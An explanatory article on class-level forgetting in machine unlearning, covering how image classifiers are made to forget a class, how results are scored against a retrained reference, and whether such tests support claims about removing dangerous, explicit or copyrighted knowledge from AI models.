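# Class-level forgetting as a test of removing dangerous, explicit or copyrighted knowledge from a classifier

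## What it means to make a classifier forget a class

Class-level forgetting, or class unlearning, means removing from a trained classifier the effect of every training example with one particular label. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of categories. If the classifier is made to forget the category "automobile", for example, it should behave as if its training data had never contained an automobile, and it should sort everything else about as well as before.

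Class-level forgetting is a standard test in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Researchers took up unlearning largely because of the legal right to erasure, and have since extended it to copyrighted, harmful and dangerous material. People sometimes take a good score on class-level forgetting as a sign that such material can be removed from a model too, but whether the score supports that conclusion depends on the details of the test.

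### From an image to one score per class

An image classifier works in two stages, which Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, write as

f(x) = Wφ(x) + b.

Here x is the image, which for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. The function φ stands for all the layers of the network except the last. It turns the image into features, a shorter list of numbers that describes the image in whatever terms proved useful during training. The last layer, or classifier head, consists of the weights W and the constants b. W has one row for each class, so the score for class k is

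zₖ = wₖ · φ(x) + bₖ,

meaning that the head multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

During training, a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the loss for an image is minus the logarithm of the probability of its correct label. The slope of this loss with respect to a score is pₖ − 1 for the correct class and pₖ for every other class. Training moves against the slope, so each image raises the score of its own label and lowers all the others. The same step also adjusts the layers inside φ, so what the network learns from automobiles is stored partly in the automobile row of the head and partly in φ, which all the classes share.

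### Forget set, retain set and retrained reference

Let D be the full training set, a collection of pairs (x, y) of an image and its label. The forget set F is the part of D whose effect someone wants to remove. The retain set R is everything else, R = D ∖ F. For class-level forgetting of a class c, the forget set is

F = {(x, y) in D : y = c},

which is how Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, set up the problem. Their goal is a model that behaves as if it had trained on R alone.

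Anyone with the data can build such a model by training on R alone, starting from new random weights. This is the retrained reference, and most of the field treats it as the gold standard. It cannot contain any effect of F, because it was not trained on F.

There is a complication. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so two runs on identical data produce two different networks. The formal definition therefore compares distributions of networks. Write A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

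U(A(D), F, R) has the same distribution as A(R).

*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) states this condition for deleting a single example. The class version covers deleting a whole set of examples at once.

Nobody can check the condition directly for a large network, so researchers compare particular quantities. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) call anything that can be computed from the weights a readout, such as the error rate on automobiles. They prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of a readout never exceeds the divergence between the two distributions of weights. If the weight distributions match, then the distributions of every readout match too. But two models can agree on one readout, such as accuracy, and differ on others.

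The main reason not to retrain after every request is the computing time it takes. In *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024) needed about 82 minutes to retrain a small image network and two and a half minutes to fine-tune the original. For a model that took weeks to train, retraining after each request is infeasible. Approximate methods start from the original model A(D) and try to get close to the retrained model A(R) in much less time.

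### A class, part of a class, or scattered examples

The definition of F allows any subset of the training data, and the choice of subset changes what a correct result looks like.

When the request covers a whole class, removing the images also removes the label. No image in R has that label, so the retrained reference cannot learn when to use it.

A request to forget a subclass removes a narrower category from within a label that the classifier keeps. CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, suits this test because each image has one of 100 fine labels and one of 20 coarse labels. The coarse label "people" covers babies, boys, girls, men and women. If a classifier that uses only the coarse labels has to forget boys, it still needs the label "people" for the other four groups. A reference model retrained without the boys will probably still label most of them "people", and nobody can say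 in advance how accurate it should be on them.

Scattered examples may come from anywhere in the dataset. They could be one person's photographs or images that an attacker has tampered with, but experimenters most often pick them at random. Forgetting them leaves every label in place, along with nearly all the features that the deleted images shared with similar images.

### Removing 5,000 automobiles or 5,000 random images

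CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes than CIFAR-100, shows how different these cases are. Its ten classes are airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, each with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Deleting all the automobiles and deleting 5,000 images at random both remove a tenth of the training data. *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (2024) is one of several works that compare these two kinds of removal.

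Take the automobiles first. The retrained reference trains on 45,000 images of nine kinds. If its head still has a tenth row for automobiles, no training image ever raises that score, and every training image lowers it. By the end the automobile score is far below the rest. Shown an automobile, the network picks one of the nine other labels, and its forget accuracy, the share of forgotten images that it labels correctly, is zero. (If the head has only nine rows, zero is the only possible result.)

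The wrong answers tend to be classes that resemble the forgotten one. The network that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues retrained without automobiles labelled most of them as trucks. *CoUn* (Khalil, Setayesh and Li, 2025) removed trucks instead, and its retrained network labelled 69.3% of them automobiles, 13.5% airplanes and 12.6% ships. The features that the network learned from the other nine classes still describe a truck reasonably well, so they place it close to the things it resembles, and the head gives it the nearest available label.

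With a random draw, about 500 of the deleted images are automobiles and about 4,500 automobiles stay behind. Those are plenty to learn from. To the retrained reference, a deleted automobile is just a photograph that it did not train on, exactly like an automobile in the test set, and the network should get it right about as often. In the random removal by Khalil and colleagues, the retrained network gave the correct label to 97.4% of the deleted trucks. The same pattern holds across whole forget sets and on harder data, including TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs:

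| Source | Dataset | Removed | Forget accuracy of retrained reference | Its test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalil and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | All trucks | 0% | 95.1% |
| Khalil and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Random tenth | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| Ding and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | One class | 0% | 94.8% |
| Ding and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Random images | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Khalil and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Random tenth | 75.7% | 75.6% |
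| Khalil and colleagues | TinyImageNet | Random tenth | 63.8% | 63.8% |

(The test accuracies for class removal must leave out the forgotten class. With its images included, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set would be wrong by construction and no score could pass 90%.)

Zero accuracy is therefore the right target for a deleted class, but not for a random tenth of the images. An unlearning method that drove accuracy on 5,000 random images to zero would produce a model quite unlike the retrained reference and make the deleted images conspicuous. Golatkar and colleagues make the same point with 100 images from a single CIFAR-10 class. Their retrained network mislabelled 19.3% of those images, not far from its 14.6% error on the test set.

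### Four simple methods

Most papers compare a new method with some of the following, all of which start from the original trained model.

- Fine-tuning on the retain set continues ordinary training with the forget set left out. The hope is that the weights drift away from whatever they had picked up from the missing examples.
- Gradient ascent on the forget set runs training backwards, moving the weights in the direction that increases the loss on the forgotten examples. Because this easily damages the other classes as well, a common variant, Negative Gradient Plus, adds ordinary training steps on the retain set.
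- Random relabelling gives each forgotten image a label drawn at random and then trains on forgotten and retained images together. The version in Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), *Deep Unlearn*, a benchmark of 18 unlearning methods, draws new labels on every pass through the data.
- Deleting the class's output removes the row wₖ and the constant bₖ from the head, so that a ten-class model has nine scores. It leaves φ alone, and an automobile produces exactly the same features as before.

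Golatkar and colleagues tested fine-tuning, gradient ascent, random relabelling and deleting the class's output on CIFAR-10. For a request to forget a whole class, the retrained reference had 100% error on the forget set. Gradient ascent and deleting the output matched it, while random relabelling reached 88.1% and fine-tuning only 10.0%. For a request to forget only 100 images of the class, the reference error was 19.3%, and none of the methods matched it. Fine-tuning, gradient ascent and random relabelling left the error at zero. Deleting the output raised it to 100% because the model could no longer use the label for any image, so this method makes sense only when the whole class must be forgotten.

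Published results for fine-tuning vary widely. In the experiments of Ding and colleagues, it made the network mislabel only 8.4% of a forgotten CIFAR-10 class. Khalil and colleagues report 100% for trucks, the same as retraining. The amount of training probably explains much of the gap. Khalil and colleagues fine-tuned for 50 passes through the data, which took more than a fifth as long as full retraining, while Ding and colleagues used about 3% of the retraining time.

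Ding and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why light fine-tuning does so little. They study linear regression with more weights than training examples, where the original model fits all its data perfectly. Its loss on the retain set is already zero, so fine-tuning on that set doesn't change the weights, and the loss on the forget set stays at zero too. Deep networks are more complicated than linear regression, but a network that labels nearly all its training images correctly is in a similar position, and changing its weights takes larger steps or longer training.

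### How researchers score the result

Forget accuracy is the fraction of the forgotten data that the model labels correctly. Many papers report its complement, "unlearning accuracy", which is 100% when the model gets every forgotten example wrong. Khalil and colleagues score the model on the deleted training images, whereas Gao and colleagues use test images of the forgotten class. Test images are arguably better for class-level forgetting, since the aim is to make the model forget the category and not just 5,000 particular photographs.

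Retain accuracy is the fraction of the kept data that the model classifies correctly. It is needed because scrambling a network's weights would make it forget automobiles along with everything else. Researchers usually also report accuracy on held-out test images, because a model can stay accurate on the training images it was meant to keep and still get worse at new ones.

Membership inference is a way to guess from a model's behaviour whether given data were used to train it. It works because networks tend to have lower loss on images they were trained on. In the simple version that Cadet and colleagues describe, the tester computes the model's loss on each forgotten example and on an equal number of examples never used for training. A second, very small classifier then predicts from the loss alone which group each example belongs to. Accuracy of 50% is no better than chance and means the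 forgotten examples look like unused ones, while accuracy near 100% means the groups are easy to distinguish. In stronger versions, the tester trains many additional models to learn how the outputs for a single example depend on whether that example was in the training data.

Some papers report an inverted membership score, which is roughly the share of forgotten images that the test classifies as not used in training. On that scale, the retrained reference of Khalil and colleagues scored 100% after the removal of all trucks and only 11.0% after the random removal, though neither model had trained on the removed images. A score should therefore be judged by its distance from the reference, since a low score alone does not show that unlearning failed. Gao and colleagues consider membership inference the wrong measure for class forgetting, because they want to know whether anyone can retrieve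 the knowledge. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues still use membership inference, but they test whether the class as a whole was ever in the training data.

Many authors average the distances from the retrained reference. After class removal, the fine-tuned model of Ding and colleagues differed from the reference by 91.64 percentage points in forget accuracy, 59.24 in membership score, 0.08 in retain accuracy and 0.40 in test accuracy, an average of 37.84. The average does not show that two of the four distances were near zero and one was above 90, so the separate figures are worth reading when a paper reports them.

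These measures all use the model's final outputs, whereas a linear probe tests its features. The tester freezes φ, passes images of every class through it, including the forgotten one, and trains a new linear head on the resulting features with the correct labels. If the new head recognises automobiles in fresh test images, the features still separate automobiles from everything else, regardless of what the old head predicted. The clearest case is deleting an output, which leaves φ unchanged, so a probe can recover what the original model could do. A high probe score does not prove that the model retains information from the forgotten images, because features learned from trucks and ships may also separate automobiles quite well. The probe therefore needs the same comparison as the other measures, with an identical probe on the retrained reference.

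## Why a whole class became the usual test

The right to erasure belongs to individuals, and one person's data usually make up a small part of a class. Researchers still came to test unlearning by removing a whole class. In some of the earliest papers on unlearning in neural networks, removing a person's data meant removing a class, because the work was meant for datasets in which every class is a person.

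### One class, one person

Golatkar and colleagues begin by asking the reader to imagine being the digit 6 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and being tired of recognition. The 6 wants a service like Lacuna, the company that erases memories in the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*. In this story, the digit 9 has already persuaded digit-reading systems to remove its score, so an image of a 9 now gets one of the other nine labels. Golatkar and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a network may still hold information about 9s and only suppress it in the output.

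In this story the digit represents both a person making a request and a category in a classifier. Their main experiments use faces, so each class is again a person. They assembled a dataset called Lacuna-10, named after the company in the film, with at least 500 photographs of each of ten celebrities. The classifier has to identify the celebrity in each photograph, so forgetting a class means honouring one person's request. They ran the same tests on CIFAR-10, where each class is a kind of animal or vehicle rather than a person.

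In *Machine Unlearning*, Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020) explicitly assume that a single individual owns all the training data of a class, "as may be the case e.g. in biometric applications", and they design a method for removing whole classes on that basis. One of their illustrations uses a small face classifier, which fits the assumption, but another removes the airplanes from CIFAR-10, which does not fit it.

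The gap between motive and test is wider in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020). The motive is Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets individuals have their personal data erased. Graves et al. tested protection against two attacks. For membership inference, they removed a set of individual examples. For model inversion, which adjusts an artificial image until the network confidently assigns it to a chosen class, they removed every example of the digit 3. Model inversion produces a typical member of a class rather than a particular training image, so a test based on it more or less requires removing a class. But many different people wrote the 3s in MNIST, so removing every 3 does not correspond to one person's request for erasure.

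The method that gives the paper its title is in fact a poor match for whole classes. During training, the model's owner records how much each batch of examples changed the weights. To forget some data, the owner subtracts the changes from every batch that contained any of them:

θ′ = θ − Σ Δₛ,

where θ stands for the trained weights and Δₛ for the change made by batch s. The result differs from retraining, because each later batch started from weights that the deleted batches had already altered. The difference is small if few batches are involved. For individual examples, the method brought the recall of the membership attack from 0.97 to 0 at once, with no further training. After the removal of the 3s, the model needed some repair training, and early inversion images still hinted at the shape of a 3. Graves and colleagues conclude that the method suits a small number of examples better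 than an entire class, and they recommend random relabelling for larger removals.

An objection to the one-person assumption appeared within a few years. *Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning* (2023) says of the work by Baumhauer and colleagues that deleting an entire class is not common in practice. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) argues instead that organisations may need to delete everything in a category, and that class removal is therefore closer to real privacy requirements than removing isolated samples. Which view fits depends on what the labels mean. If a company's door camera has one class per employee, an employee who leaves can reasonably ask for their class to be forgotten. In a classifier of skin diseases, each patient supplies only a few of the images in a class, so deleting the class would also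 remove every other patient's images.

### A celebrity or 100 photographs of the celebrity

Golatkar and colleagues compared removing one celebrity with removing 100 photographs of that celebrity. They ran the comparison on a small convolutional network and on a version of ResNet-18, a widely used image network. The table gives the percentage of forgotten photographs that each model mislabelled. The best method is the one whose percentage is closest to that of the retrained reference.

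| Network | Removed | Retrained reference | Fine-tuning | Gradient ascent | Random relabelling | Deleting the output | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | One celebrity | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 90.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Small network | 100 photographs | 15.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 100 | 8.0 |
| ResNet | One celebrity | 100 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 90.3 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet | 100 photographs | 29.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 100 | 17.7 |

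The last column shows one of their own methods, which adds random noise to the weights, mostly where the retained images depend on them least. When used to remove a celebrity from the small network, it left a retain error of 3.3%, while the other methods left none.

When the task was to forget a whole celebrity, gradient ascent, deleting the output and adding noise all matched the reference or came within a third of a point of it. None of the methods matched it when the task was to forget 100 photographs. Gradient ascent went from a near-perfect result to no visible effect, probably because about 300 photographs of the same person stayed in the training data and kept raising the score that gradient ascent was meant to lower. The same difference appeared on CIFAR-10.

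Golatkar and colleagues also measured relearning time, because they did not regard a matching error rate as proof of forgetting. They trained each model again on the full dataset, including the forgotten images, and counted the passes through the data until the loss fell below a fixed threshold. For the model with a deleted output, they first filled the class's row with random numbers so that there was something to retrain. The network relearned quickly after fine-tuning, gradient ascent, random relabelling or deletion of the output. Networks with added noise took longer, closer to the time needed by a network never trained on the forgotten images. Gradient ascent and deletion had therefore reached 100% error while leaving much of what the network had learned in its weights.

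Random relabelling also made the network assign almost equal probability to every label for a forgotten image, whereas a retrained network usually gives some labels a higher probability than others. An attacker could therefore use the model's confidence to identify forgotten images more easily than before. Golatkar and colleagues call this a Streisand effect, because trying to hide something can draw attention to it.

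They also calculated an upper limit on the information about the forgotten data that their noise method left in the weights. For faces in the small network, the limit was 3,300 nats (a unit of information equal to about 1.4 bits) after removing 100 photographs and 13,200 after removing a celebrity. For CIFAR-10, it was 33,400 nats for 100 images and 458,100 for a class. The true amounts may be much lower. Still, the limits suggest that a whole class leaves more information behind to remove, even though the error rates show that it is easy to make a model mislabel one.

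### Why experimenters find it convenient

The test spread well beyond datasets of faces, largely for practical reasons. The labels already define the forget set. *SUPREME*, a software framework for running unlearning experiments (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026), selects it with the single condition y = c. Anyone who has the dataset can reproduce that selection exactly, while a random selection changes with the random seed. The label also identifies test images of the same category, so SUPREME can check whether the model has lost the category or only the particular training images. A random sample has no matching test images, so for random removals the framework has to score the model on the deleted training images themselves.

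Experimenters also know in advance that the correct forget accuracy for a deleted class is zero. For a random sample, they have to train the reference model to find the correct accuracy, which varies with the dataset.

A method can use this known answer directly in its training targets. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) takes the original model's probabilities for a forgotten image, sets the forgotten class to zero and rescales the others to add up to one. If the original model gives an image of an automobile 0.90 for "automobile", 0.08 for "truck" and 0.02 for "ship", the new targets are 0, 0.80 and 0.20. The method trains the model towards these targets without using any retained data. Only the zero is based on how a retrained model is known to behave. The other two targets rest on the assumption that a network trained without automobiles would divide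 its probability between trucks and ships in the same proportions as the original, which is not guaranteed.

A third convenience is that removing a whole class has a large effect. *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening* (2024) notes that removing scattered CIFAR-10 images changes very little, because so many similar images remain. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) measured the difference in *MUBox*, a benchmark of 23 unlearning methods. Their original CIFAR-10 model labelled all its training images correctly. After retraining without the forgotten images, accuracy on those images was 0% when they made up a whole class, 93.4% when they were 1,000 images from one class, and 90.1% when they were 1,000 images drawn from all classes. A method that did nothing would therefore miss the retrained model's accuracy by 100 points in the whole-class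 test, but by only 6.6 points when the forgotten images were part of one class.

Large effects are also easier to separate from chance. Andreou and colleagues repeated their experiments with ten random seeds on photographs of 105 celebrities. When they removed whole celebrities from a ResNet-18, random relabelling matched the reference's forget accuracy every time. When they removed a random 0.1% of the training images, its forget accuracy fell short of the reference's by 49 points on average, with a standard deviation of 34. Some of that spread arises because the forget set had only about 18 photographs, so each one accounts for more than five points. Random removal can give steady results with a larger sample. When Khalil and colleagues deleted a random tenth of CIFAR-10, one common method had standard deviations of a fraction of a point.

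Finally, the usual datasets are small and familiar. Graves and colleagues say they chose MNIST and CIFAR-100 partly because many other experiments use them. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) justifies CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by their balanced classes, moderate size and established baselines. Small networks on small images also take little compute to train, which makes it practical to train a separate reference model for each class and seed. The reasoning is somewhat circular, since each paper that uses CIFAR-10 for comparability adds to the reasons for using it again.

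The test also works at a larger scale. In *Deep Unlearning*, Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023) removed classes from a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, trained on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs. Accuracy on the removed class fell below 1%, while accuracy on the other classes dropped by about 1.5 points. The method needed only about 1,500 images because it estimates from a few examples which directions in the network's features distinguish the unwanted class. Kodge and colleagues, too, start from laws that let users withdraw their personal data and then test the removal of object categories.

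### Still standard in 2026

Li and colleagues reviewed 49 papers on unlearning in image classifiers published between 2019 and 2024, and they describe class-wise forgetting as "the most popular scenario in existing unlearning studies". Their review does not count how many papers used each kind of forget set, so this is an informed impression rather than a measurement. They also group class-wise forgetting with random forgetting as the simplest scenarios and urge researchers to test more widely.

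Papers from 2025 and 2026 still test unlearning by removing whole classes. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) removes 100 classes at a time. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (July 2026) removes one class from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Lacuna-10, a ten-class set of faces, and runs a separate test on a random tenth of the training data. Gao and colleagues remove single classes and groups of three, ten or twenty. *Learning with Unlearning* (November 2026) removes each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn.

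Some recent work still removes whole classes, but under harder conditions. In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) consider a request to forget a class that comes with only a few of its images. Their method passes those images through the network, finds the late units that respond most strongly, weakens the connections into and out of them, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. With five images of a CIFAR-10 class, the resulting model was 0.21 points from the retrained reference on their distance measure, compared with 90 points for Selective Synaptic Dampening, an established method that estimates which weights matter most to the forget set. A new method now adds little by removing a CIFAR-10 class using all 5,000 of its images, so researchers compete to do it with less data and computing.

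Researchers have also given a wider range of reasons for forgetting whole classes. Besides privacy, Zhou and colleagues mention face recognition, the removal of backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in the training data) and semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, add data poisoning and bias removal. In face recognition, a class can correspond to one person, as in the original argument. The other uses are less closely tied to individual classes, because a backdoor or a bias need not match any one label.

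### A minimum for methods to pass

Class-level forgetting is best defended as a minimum requirement. If a model still labels trucks correctly after a method was supposed to make it forget them, the method has failed. The reference model, retrained without trucks, has zero accuracy on them, so an accuracy of 70% rules out exact unlearning and any useful approximation to it.

A minimum is only worth having if some methods fall short of it, and several do. Li and colleagues removed the first class of CIFAR-10, the airplanes, with the settings that each method's original paper recommends. These are some of the results:

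| Method | How it works | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy, all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains from scratch without the class | 0% | 84.2% |
| SCRUB | Fine-tunes with the original model as a teacher | 0% | 83.6% |
| SalUn | Relabels at random and changes only the most relevant weights | 3.5% | 84.3% |
| UNSIR | Damages the class with specially trained noise, then repairs the rest | 70.5% | 89.2% |
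| ℓ1-sparsity | Fine-tunes while pushing weights towards zero | 97.0% | 91.8% |
| GKT | Trains a new model without access to the original data | 0% | 9.8% |

The test accuracy includes the airplanes, which a successful method should get wrong, so the high figures for UNSIR and ℓ1-sparsity indicate failure. GKT has a perfect forget accuracy only because its model no longer recognises anything and performs at the level of guessing. That is why the minimum has to include retain accuracy.

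The result for UNSIR is especially notable because the method was designed to forget whole classes. Andreou and colleagues found the same weakness with faces, where UNSIR left a ResNet-18's forget accuracy 89 points above the reference, compared with 29 points for fine-tuning. Their membership test on the same models barely distinguished any of the methods, so plain forget accuracy was the more useful check.

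Some failures may be due more to the settings than to the method. When Khalil and colleagues used ℓ1-sparsity to remove trucks from CIFAR-10, their model mislabelled every truck. Li and colleagues deliberately kept each method's published settings, so their results show how well those settings transfer to a new experiment but not how well each method could do after tuning.

Class-level forgetting is a reasonable minimum test for methods that claim to remove classes, but a much weaker one for methods with another purpose. When Li and colleagues used PGU, a gradient-based method, to remove all the airplanes, forget accuracy was still 85%. When they removed only 1,000 airplanes, PGU came within 1.6 points of the retrained reference, closer than any other approximate method. Someone who needed to delete only part of a class would be wrong to reject PGU because it failed to remove a whole one.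 The same applies to the amnesiac method, which Graves and colleagues recommend for single records.

The defence also doesn't show that a method that passes has removed what the network knew. Golatkar and colleagues raised this problem in 2019 with the digit 9, and Dehghani and colleagues repeat the warning for current methods. Muizz and colleagues tested it directly by comparing unlearning methods with a trivial mask, which, like deleting the class's output, only stops the model from choosing that label. By their measure, the mask came as close to the retrained reference as any of the unlearning methods. Forget and retain accuracy can reveal when a method leaves the model still naming the class or ruins its performance on the other classes, but they give no reason to prefer an elaborate unlearning method to a mask.

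## From a class to dangerous, explicit or copyrighted knowledge: the argument and its premises

Some papers treat success on the class-level test as progress towards removing dangerous, explicit or copyrighted material from AI models. This inference depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail separately.

### Six premises

The argument runs: this method made a classifier forget a class, so it can remove sensitive knowledge from a model. The conclusion follows only if all of these premises hold:

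1. What the requester wants gone is something that a classifier holds as a class.
2. A model retrained without the forgotten data is the right target.
3. Low forget accuracy shows that the method has removed the knowledge.
4. The class label matches the target concept, meaning the thing that the requester wants gone.
5. The requester has identified all the relevant material and asks for its removal at once.
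6. Success on one class predicts success on other classes, datasets and models, with little damage to everything else.

The usual experiment cannot test all of these premises. On CIFAR-10, the experimenter picks a label and then takes every image that carries it, so the label matches the target and the forget set is complete by construction. In practice, either condition may fail. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, object that researchers usually assume the label matches the target, although a real request need not follow the categories a model was trained on.

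Class-level forgetting also does not distinguish between two goals. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent, including instances that nobody listed. On this account, deleting specified copyrighted texts is untraining, while removing dangerous knowledge, sexually explicit imagery or an artist's style is unlearning. The two goals coincide in class-level forgetting because the forget set contains every training example of the concept. A good score therefore cannot show whether a method could remove a concept given only a handful of examples.

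The problem of suppression, which Golatkar and colleagues raised with the digit 9, applies to the premise about low forget accuracy. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) repeats the warning.

### Papers that connect the two

Papers rarely state the argument in full. More often, the introduction mentions harmful material and the experiments then remove an object category. Ha, Park and Yoon (2025) begin *Unlearning's Blind Spots* with privacy law and the child sexual abuse material found in LAION-5B, a very large collection of web images, and present unlearning as a remedy for such problems. Their experiments remove classes from CIFAR, TinyImageNet and CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of faces. The faces fit the privacy motive well, but none of the three datasets is a proxy for abuse material. Zhu and colleagues likewise mention that people may want biased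 and inappropriate content erased, and then work with CIFAR-100 categories such as boy and girl.

Researchers often introduce a paper by listing the motives of their whole field before turning to one narrow problem in it, so it would be unfair to read every such introduction as a claim about what the experiments prove.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) go further in *SalUn* by testing sensitive material as well as ordinary classes. They present SalUn as the first principled method that can erase data, classes or concepts from both image classifiers and image generators. They highlight its use to stop Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, from producing nudity.

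SalUn first measures how strongly each weight affects the loss on the forget set. It then freezes the weights with the least effect, by default half of the total, and trains the rest. In a classifier, it trains them on the forget set with random labels. In a generator, it moves the output for the forgotten prompt towards the output for another prompt, so that a request for a nude person produces an image of a clothed one.

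The main classifier experiments in the paper remove random images. An appendix reports the removal of a CIFAR-10 class, and another experiment asks a small image generator to forget airplanes. Putting the two side by side shows how well results on the classifier predict results on the generator:

| Method | Forgotten class mislabelled by the classifier | Classifier's accuracy on retained training images | Generator told to forget airplanes |
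|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100% | 100% | Draws unrelated images instead, other classes intact |
| ℓ1-sparsity | 100% | 97.9% | Still draws airplanes |
| SalUn | 99.9% | 99.9% | Stops drawing airplanes, other classes mostly intact |
| Gradient ascent | 99.9% | 38.9% | Draws other classes badly |
| Random relabelling | 89.3% | 99.9% | Draws other classes badly |
| Fine-tuning | 31.7% | 99.9% | Still draws airplanes |

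ℓ1-sparsity is the most informative case. On the classifier it did as well as SalUn, since both differed from the retrained reference by an average of 0.56 percentage points over four measures. On the generator it failed to remove the airplanes. Fan and colleagues conclude that existing methods for classifiers are "insufficient" for image generation. Their evidence for the older methods is mainly a set of sample images, so it does not show how far each one fell short. Still, it counts against the premise that success on one class predicts success elsewhere, and it comes from a paper that people might cite in support of that premise.

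The nudity experiment also differs from the class test because the model had never trained on the forget set. Fan and colleagues made that set by having Stable Diffusion itself generate 800 images from the prompt "a photo of a nude person". Retraining without those images would give back the original model, which readily produces nudity, so the retrained reference is useless as a target. Fan and colleagues instead gave the altered model a standard collection of inappropriate prompts and used a detector called NudeNet to count exposed body parts in the results. Images from the model altered with SalUn showed fewer than those from the original model and two rival methods.

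*SalUn* therefore shows that changing only the weights that matter most to the forgotten material can work in both kinds of model, with some adaptation. Its evidence about nudity comes from its nudity experiment, and the classifier result adds little to that evidence.

### Recognising an image and producing one

A classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of each label y for a given image x. A text-to-image generator does roughly the reverse and samples from p(x | c), the distribution of images x that fit a prompt c. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a label y,

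p(x | y) = p(y | x) · p(x) / p(y).

A classifier can recognise a class, but producing pictures of it also requires p(x), which describes what real images look like in general and which a classifier does not provide. A classifier also outputs much less information than an image generator. A generator of small colour pictures has to fill in 3,072 numbers for each one, while the label from a ten-class classifier carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

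*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), written by specialists in machine learning, law and policy, contrasts classifiers with generative models. Unlearning can change which label a classifier gives to an image, but the list of possible labels usually stays the same. The possible outputs of a generative model are far more varied. When researchers applied unlearning to generative models, they therefore aimed to control what the model produces as well as to remove the influence of training data.

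Recognition and production overlap somewhat, because the model inversion attack that Graves and colleagues tested extracts something like a picture from a classifier. The picture tends to be rough, since the attack has no model of the image distribution p(x) to keep it realistic, but it can still be a serious leak if every image in the class shows the same person. If the class is "revolver", the attacker gets a poor picture of a revolver, and much better ones are easy to find online.

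The first premise also fits face recognition best. Someone who asks a company to make its door camera forget them objects to being recognised, and forget accuracy measures the loss of recognition. For weapons, explicit images and copyrighted characters, the harm usually comes from something a classifier does not do.

### A weapons class

ImageNet's thousand categories include revolvers and assault rifles, so a classifier can have a weapons class. A researcher could try to remove that class with the method Kodge and colleagues used on other ImageNet classes, but it is less clear who would ask for this.

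Most people who want weapons knowledge removed from AI worry that a model will explain a procedure to someone who could not have worked it out alone. Bogen and colleagues quote an international report prepared for the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, which suggests that unlearning could help remove capabilities useful for making explosives or biological and chemical weapons. An image classifier only labels images. Given a photograph of a revolver, it returns "revolver", a word that most people who saw the photograph could have supplied themselves.

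Removing the class would therefore do nothing to stop anyone from building a weapon, but it would make it harder to use the classifier to find weapons, for example in luggage or in pictures posted online.

Recognition itself can do harm. If a classifier guided a surveillance or targeting system, its developer might want to remove the weapons class to keep customers from using it that way. Removing the class would help, at least until somebody trained a replacement on labelled photographs. But the literature on removing dangerous knowledge is mostly about knowledge of weapons rather than the ability to recognise them.

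Dangerous knowledge also tends not to have its own label, and it is much harder to categorize than a photograph of a rifle. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from an ordinary high-school chemistry course. The course consists of harmless facts, so there is no obvious set of examples to delete, and deleting all of school chemistry would remove far too much.

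### Explicit images and the moderation filter

Many people and organizations have reason to want explicit images out of an AI system, including people shown in them without consent, online platforms, and regulators. What they should ask for depends on what the system does with such images.

An image generator can produce new explicit images. Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, give this as a reason for unlearning and test the removal of explicit content directly in Stable Diffusion. A generator that can no longer produce explicit images no longer does the harm of making them. But explicit images may not form a class that can be removed. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (2026) lists them, along with individual faces, among data that no class or prompt identifies, and so treats them separately from class unlearning. The same paper does count nudity as a removable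 concept in text-prompted models, because a prompt can identify it there.

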